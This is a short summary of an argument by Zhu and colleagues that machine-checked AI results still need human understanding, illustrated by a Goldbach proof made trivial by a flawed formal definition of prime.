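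Zhu and colleagues earlier argued for designing AI tasks so that machines can verify the results. They still hold that view, but add that verifying a result doesn't make anyone understand it. They argue that even if AI produced and checked results more reliably than people could, people would still need understanding to decide what they want, settle shared priorities and satisfy their curiosity. They support this with arguments and two imagined cases, not experiments. But the argument doesn't depend on people being better than AI at anything, so further progress in AI would not refute it.

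Even with a perfect checker, people must still understand the statement it has checked. For example, suppose the statement is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, the proof would take one line, because any even number n is the sum of the odd numbers 1 and n − 1. The checker would correctly accept this proof. To notice that the result was worthless, someone would have to compare the definition with what mathematicians mean by a prime.
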